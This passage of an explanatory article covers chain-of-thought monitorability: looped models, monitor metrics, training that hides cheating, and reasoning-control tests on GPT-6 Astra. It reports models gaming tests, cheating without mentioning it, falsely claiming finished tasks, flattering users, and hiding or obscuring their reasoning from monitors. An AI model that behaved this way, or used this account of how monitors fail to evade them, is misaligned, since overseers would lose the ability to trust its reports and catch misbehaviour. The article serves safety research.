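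The depth figure comes from OpenAI, while the claim that Astra uses looping comes from press reports. The evidence for looping is fairly good. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which suggests that it did use the technique. But as late as December 5, draganover wrote only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. No public evidence supports claims that Astra reasons mainly in activations, and it still writes reasoning tokens before it answers.

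Even if Astra is looped, looping may not be the main reason it can do so much more than its predecessors without written reasoning. Raschka credits most of its general improvement to better training methods and data. He also disputes that looping hides the chain of thought, because a looped model still writes one, and OpenAI has kept most of that text from users since o1. But a deeper pass, whether it comes from looping or from more ordinary layers, can do steps that a shallower model would have to write down, and then even readers inside the company can't see those steps in the text.

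On November 10, OpenAI gave more detail in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote. The paper supports the earlier evidence that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and it reports that some changes in architecture strengthen this ability too. It uses the ability as one of two rough indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. This is consistent with what Pachocki wrote in September, since the decline could have happened without any change in design, but it means that architecture can add to the problem, according to OpenAI itself.

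Anthropic and Google don't appear to have said publicly whether their main models use looping or latent feedback. The openly available looped models come mostly from Chinese developers, such as Nanbeige and ByteDance, whose Ouro-Thinking model runs 48 layers four times.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests how outsiders could learn how much unwritten reasoning a model's design allows without seeing the design. Companies would regularly report the serial depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and outside evaluators would verify the figures. The evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false claims to them. Each company would publish a policy on designs that allow much more unwritten reasoning, and would disclose whether its agents pass activations to one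 another. To protect trade secrets, a company could report a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated the same way. Anyone could check the open model's depth, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's.

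## What can someone monitoring a model learn from its reasoning tokens?

A model's serial depth limits how much reasoning it can leave unwritten, but someone in charge of an AI agent usually wants to know something more practical. For example, a company that leaves a coding agent to fix bugs overnight wants to know whether it fixed them or tampered with the tests. Nobody has time to read everything the agent wrote, so the company has another model, called a monitor, read it and flag anything suspicious. The monitor may still be able to tell whether the agent tampered with the tests, even if the agent's reasoning text leaves out most of what happened in its activations.

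*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a model's honest reasoning in French has low monitorability for a monitor that knows only English.

Monitorability can be high even when faithfulness is poor, because a monitor needs only the information relevant to its question. In one case, a model that was supposed to repair some code wrote that the tests checked only one function, and that it could make this function always return "true". Even if the text had left out every other cause of the model's behaviour, this would have been enough for a monitor looking for cheating.

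In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe two ways that monitoring can fail. The reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning that the text lacks the relevant information, or the monitor may be unable to understand the text. If one monitor fails and another succeeds, the information must have been there. If every monitor fails, we can't tell which problem caused the failure.

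### Why the text might contain useful evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that reasoning tokens are likely to contain useful evidence because hard tasks require written steps and because models tend to write down their intentions even when they don't have to.

Because tokens serve as a model's working memory, a model has to write out some steps of any reasoning too long for one forward pass. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, probably take that much planning, so some of the plan would have to pass through the tokens. A monitor could read that part if the model used words in their ordinary sense.

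Anthropic tested that condition on Claude Mythos Preview and described the result in an April 2026 risk report. When it replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well. If the model had depended on a code hidden in its exact wording, we would expect the paraphrase to have lowered its score. The test covered only mathematics, where a paraphrase has to keep the numbers and equations.

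The tendency to write down intentions probably comes from human text. Someone who writes "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests" is likely to skip some tests next. Baker and colleagues express this as

P(cheat | that sentence) > P(honest fix | that sentence)

For a model trained on such text, writing the sentence makes cheating more likely. If the cheating earns a reward, reinforcement learning makes both the cheating and the sentence that led to it more likely in future. Models have written things as blunt as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task.

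Baker and colleagues measured how much such sentences help a monitor. During training, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every programming task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the software skip tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored the model for cheating. The table shows the share of cheating attempts GPT-4o caught.

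| What the monitor could see | Ending the program early | Skipping tests | Both tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final outputs and reasoning text | 93% | 97% | 95% |

So a monitor that was worse at programming than the model it watched could still catch nearly all of this cheating. The researchers knew how many cases the monitor had missed because they could easily find these two tricks by searching the code afterwards. They had no such count for subtler cheating.

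Reasoning text can also help researchers interpret a model's behaviour in tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests run by the safety organisation Apollo Research. At max effort, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo didn't treat this as strong evidence about its alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

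Neither reason guarantees that misbehaviour will show up in the text. A model can do some harmful things without much reasoning, and further training could remove its tendency to write down its intentions. Guan and colleagues found cases where the model's tools had failed and it claimed to have finished the task anyway. A model can tell such a lie without reasoning about it first, and in some of these cases the reasoning text contained no sign of it.

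Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning gives a complete and accurate account of its thinking. It makes the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview's reasoning text doesn't discuss a topic, the model probably hasn't done any long, step-by-step reasoning about it. The model could still have thought about the topic within a single pass. Finding no suspicious plan in the text is therefore some evidence against an elaborate plan, but very little against a simple one.

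### Three kinds of test

To measure monitorability, researchers need to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues use 13 evaluations of three kinds to find out.

An intervention test changes the prompt and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The hint experiments are intervention tests, but a model may pick the hinted answer for other reasons. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one. The hint raises the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must be responsible for at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 71%, of the cases where the model sees the hint and picks that answer. A monitor gets the full detection score if it attributes at least that share of those cases to the hint.

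This is a lenient standard. A model that follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options would produce exactly these figures. The hint would then cause 94% (0.80 ÷ 0.85) of the hinted answers, and a monitor could miss about a quarter of these cases and still get the maximum score.

A process test uses questions that have only a few known solution methods. One asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, given its average lifetime and how far it travelled before it decayed. Experts listed three ways to solve this. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the test checks whether the monitor can find that method in the text.

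An outcome-property test uses behaviour that a program or another model can check. In some of these tests, the model has to write code that runs impossibly fast. If the code passes, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should be able to detect the cheating.

All three kinds of test use the same basic score:

monitorability = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases correctly left alone

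Process tests set the second share to 1, because a model can use a valid method and still get the answer wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest work scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if only one attempt in a hundred involved cheating, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

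The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. But a company that uses a monitor every day has to deal with the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions involve misbehaviour, and the monitor correctly classifies 95% of those and 95% of the rest. It scores 0.90, but it flags 95 real cases and 4,995 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 54 is genuine.

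False alarms were the main weakness in most outcome-property tests. Guan and colleagues expect fewer in ordinary use, and they report that false alarms haven't been a major problem when OpenAI monitors its own employees' coding agents for deception.

### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Monitors in these tests did much better with only the reasoning text than with only the model's actions and answers, and usually did best with both. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer, perhaps because longer reasoning is more likely to contain some mention of what influenced the model.

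The results varied by task. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports very low monitorability on a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. In that test, the model judges who is in the wrong in a real-life dispute, and its verdict may shift if the user is involved in the dispute or offers an opinion. Among the models whose full reasoning outsiders could read, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may follow the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily.

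OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes to see whether larger ones were harder to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may be able to do more of its reasoning in activations. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform as well as a larger model at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation overall.

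Suppose, for illustration, that a model with 32 billion weights solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and one with 8 billion needs 6,000. At two operations per weight for each token, and leaving out attention, they would use:

| Model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights | 1,000 | 6.4 × 10¹³ |
| 8 billion weights | 6,000 | 9.6 × 10¹³ |

The smaller model would use 50% more computation, and the monitor would have six times as much text to examine. The company could instead use the extra computation to let the larger model reason for longer, which would make it slightly more capable than the smaller one but harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the capability lost by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax".

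There are reasons to be cautious about this trade. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. The researchers measured capability in mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects used in the models' reinforcement learning. They also didn't compare how long users would wait. In our example, if the smaller model generated each token in a quarter of the time but needed six times as many tokens, users would wait 50% longer.

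Another way to get more text is to question the model after it has answered. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint they were given, with the original question, reasoning and answer still in the context. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. The monitor learned more when it could see the model's reasoning about the follow-up question as well as its reply. A company could limit the cost by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

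Using a stronger monitor, or letting it reason for longer, generally helped too. Longer reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the monitored model's reasoning text.

### Training can spoil the evidence

If a monitor can detect cheating in the reasoning text, a developer might be tempted to penalize that text during training. Baker and colleagues tried this with a model weaker than OpenAI's best. They rewarded the model only if its code passed the tests and a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning.

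At first this worked well. The model solved more problems honestly than one trained without the monitor, and cheated no more often. But later in training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. It still cheated less than the other model, but at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The model would discuss sensible ways to fix the code in its reasoning, and then change a test so that it passed.

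The formula that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero shows how this can happen. Suppose that 16 attempts at a problem turn out like this:

| Attempts | What happened | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solved honestly | 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | Cheated without writing about it | 1 | 1.7 |
| 8 | Cheated and wrote about it | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4 | Failed | 0 | −0.6 |

Training reinforces cheating that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning as much as it reinforces honest work, because both earn the same reward. If this silent cheating is easier to learn, it can become more common than honest work. The developer would see fewer alarms in both cases and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

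The result may not apply to more complicated cheating. Changing a test takes little planning, and the monitor in this experiment couldn't see the model's actions. A trick that required a long calculation would be harder to carry out without writing about it. But Baker and colleagues expect that improved models will be capable of more complex cheating without readable reasoning, so they recommend against strong pressure on the reasoning text.

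Guan and colleagues later checked whether their tests would detect damage of this kind. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and some of it was eventually a single word such as "Weasel", which the tests easily detected. They penalized another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating, and only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop. A developer who ran only a few tests could therefore miss the effect of an accidental penalty on a narrow topic.

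Training pressure can also affect the reasoning text indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment that penalizes a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and checks whether the word also becomes rarer in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues note that such effects sometimes occur. Even fixing the flaws that a monitor finds could slightly affect the reasoning over time, because cheating that the monitor misses would still earn rewards.

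Developers have also exposed reasoning text to training by accident. Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and mathematics tasks. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

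Reward code that only checks whether an answer is correct might ignore the reasoning even when it has access to it. But in some cases the code included models that rate the quality of a response, and Anthropic acknowledges that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't know whether this significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing it in the text.

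According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an earlier mistake of the same kind had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process then so that the mistake couldn't happen again.

Mythos Preview may also have inherited a habit of keeping harmful content out of its reasoning. Early in its training, it learned from text written by previous Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the earliest had an incentive to keep such content out of their reasoning, and the habit could pass from one model to the next even if the developer no longer rewarded it.

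### How much control do models have over their reasoning?

A model that could control what it writes in its reasoning could also make that reasoning less informative, without any special training. Researchers measure this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks from March 2026. Each task combines an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning well either.

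Short texts are easier to control than long ones, so OpenAI compares models on reasoning of similar length. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra gives these results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one task, the models had to alternate between uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. Much of GPT-5.5's reasoning was about whether and how to follow this instruction, but the model did not follow it. Astra wrote the whole calculation in alternating case. All three models got the right answer.

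The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase in its own tests, where Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning, as in earlier models.

But a model can follow an instruction about style without hiding its reasoning. Astra's physics calculation was still readable in alternating letters. Another task asked about the nickname of an American official and told the models to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. This result looks more worrying, although Astra only had to recall a name and may not have needed any reasoning tokens. A question with many dependent steps would better test whether Astra can solve a problem while writing about something else.

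### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked it to change how it reasoned. OpenAI ran an updated version of the tests by Guan and colleagues, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could see only the reasoning text, it did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. The gap was especially large at medium effort, where Astra's reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and Astra more often wrote little or nothing.

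Most of the gap therefore came from shorter texts that left out or weakened the evidence. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought matched for length, but on two tests Astra remained harder to monitor. In one, the model diagnoses a patient from medical records, which in some prompts include the patient's opinion. That opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning looked like an independent medical argument.

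Astra's wording could also make cheating look more innocent. On impossible programming tasks, it often described a workaround as an ordinary way to organize the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rules. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In the medical test, for example, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often. But some of the other gains came from flaws in the tests, and a monitor that saw everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

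Testers also found that Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection when they told it to, but it didn't seem able to hide long reasoning that a task required.

These results weaken both reasons for expecting evidence in the text. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so. Astra needs written reasoning less because it can do much more in a single pass, as its no-reasoning time horizon suggests. A monitor should still have something to read when a task requires written steps.

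Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three explanations for why OpenAI can rely less and less on reasoning text:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free from pressure.
- Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and changing it.
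- Better training on text has made models much more capable without written reasoning.

The evidence for the last two is fairly direct, since OpenAI found that control and no-reasoning ability rose sharply together with Astra. It was still investigating why control had increased so much. In Astra, unlike earlier models, control grew especially during reinforcement learning. OpenAI was fairly confident that it hadn't significantly rewarded or punished the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that architectural changes hadn't caused the difference in control. Indirect pressure, as in Pachocki's first explanation, remains a possible cause, but the card includes no measurement of it.

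OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests found the model more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It monitors all of Astra's tool use with a system that reads actions as well as reasoning and takes significant computing power to run. OpenAI expects that if later models become harder to monitor by a similar amount, it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has other ways to show that a model is well aligned, but the card doesn't specify the limit.

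### Who can read the tokens?

OpenAI's monitors can read Astra's full reasoning, but customers can't. Pachocki says the company has hidden the raw text since o1 mainly to protect it from pressure in training. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

Hiding a model's reasoning from users can keep it useful for monitoring, because a company is responsible for what it shows them. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model might write some of the details in its reasoning before deciding to refuse. If users could see this, the company would have to train the model to leave such details out, which could also teach it to leave out signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether companies should show reasoning to users, partly because of this risk.

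A common compromise is to have another model summarize the reasoning for the user, so that the reasoning itself can stay unrestricted. The protection is incomplete because the reasoning still affects the reward if users read the summaries before choosing between two responses and the company trains on their choices.

Summaries also limit what outsiders can check. Guan and colleagues left the Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 out of their comparison because the companies provided only summarized reasoning. Apollo had access to Astra's chain of thought but not to Sol's, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead.

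Sometimes a monitor doesn't receive even a summary. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on long, simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The institute had planned to use these summaries to monitor models during its cybersecurity evaluations, and it warned that this many missing summaries could undermine the method if the problem also occurs in ordinary use.
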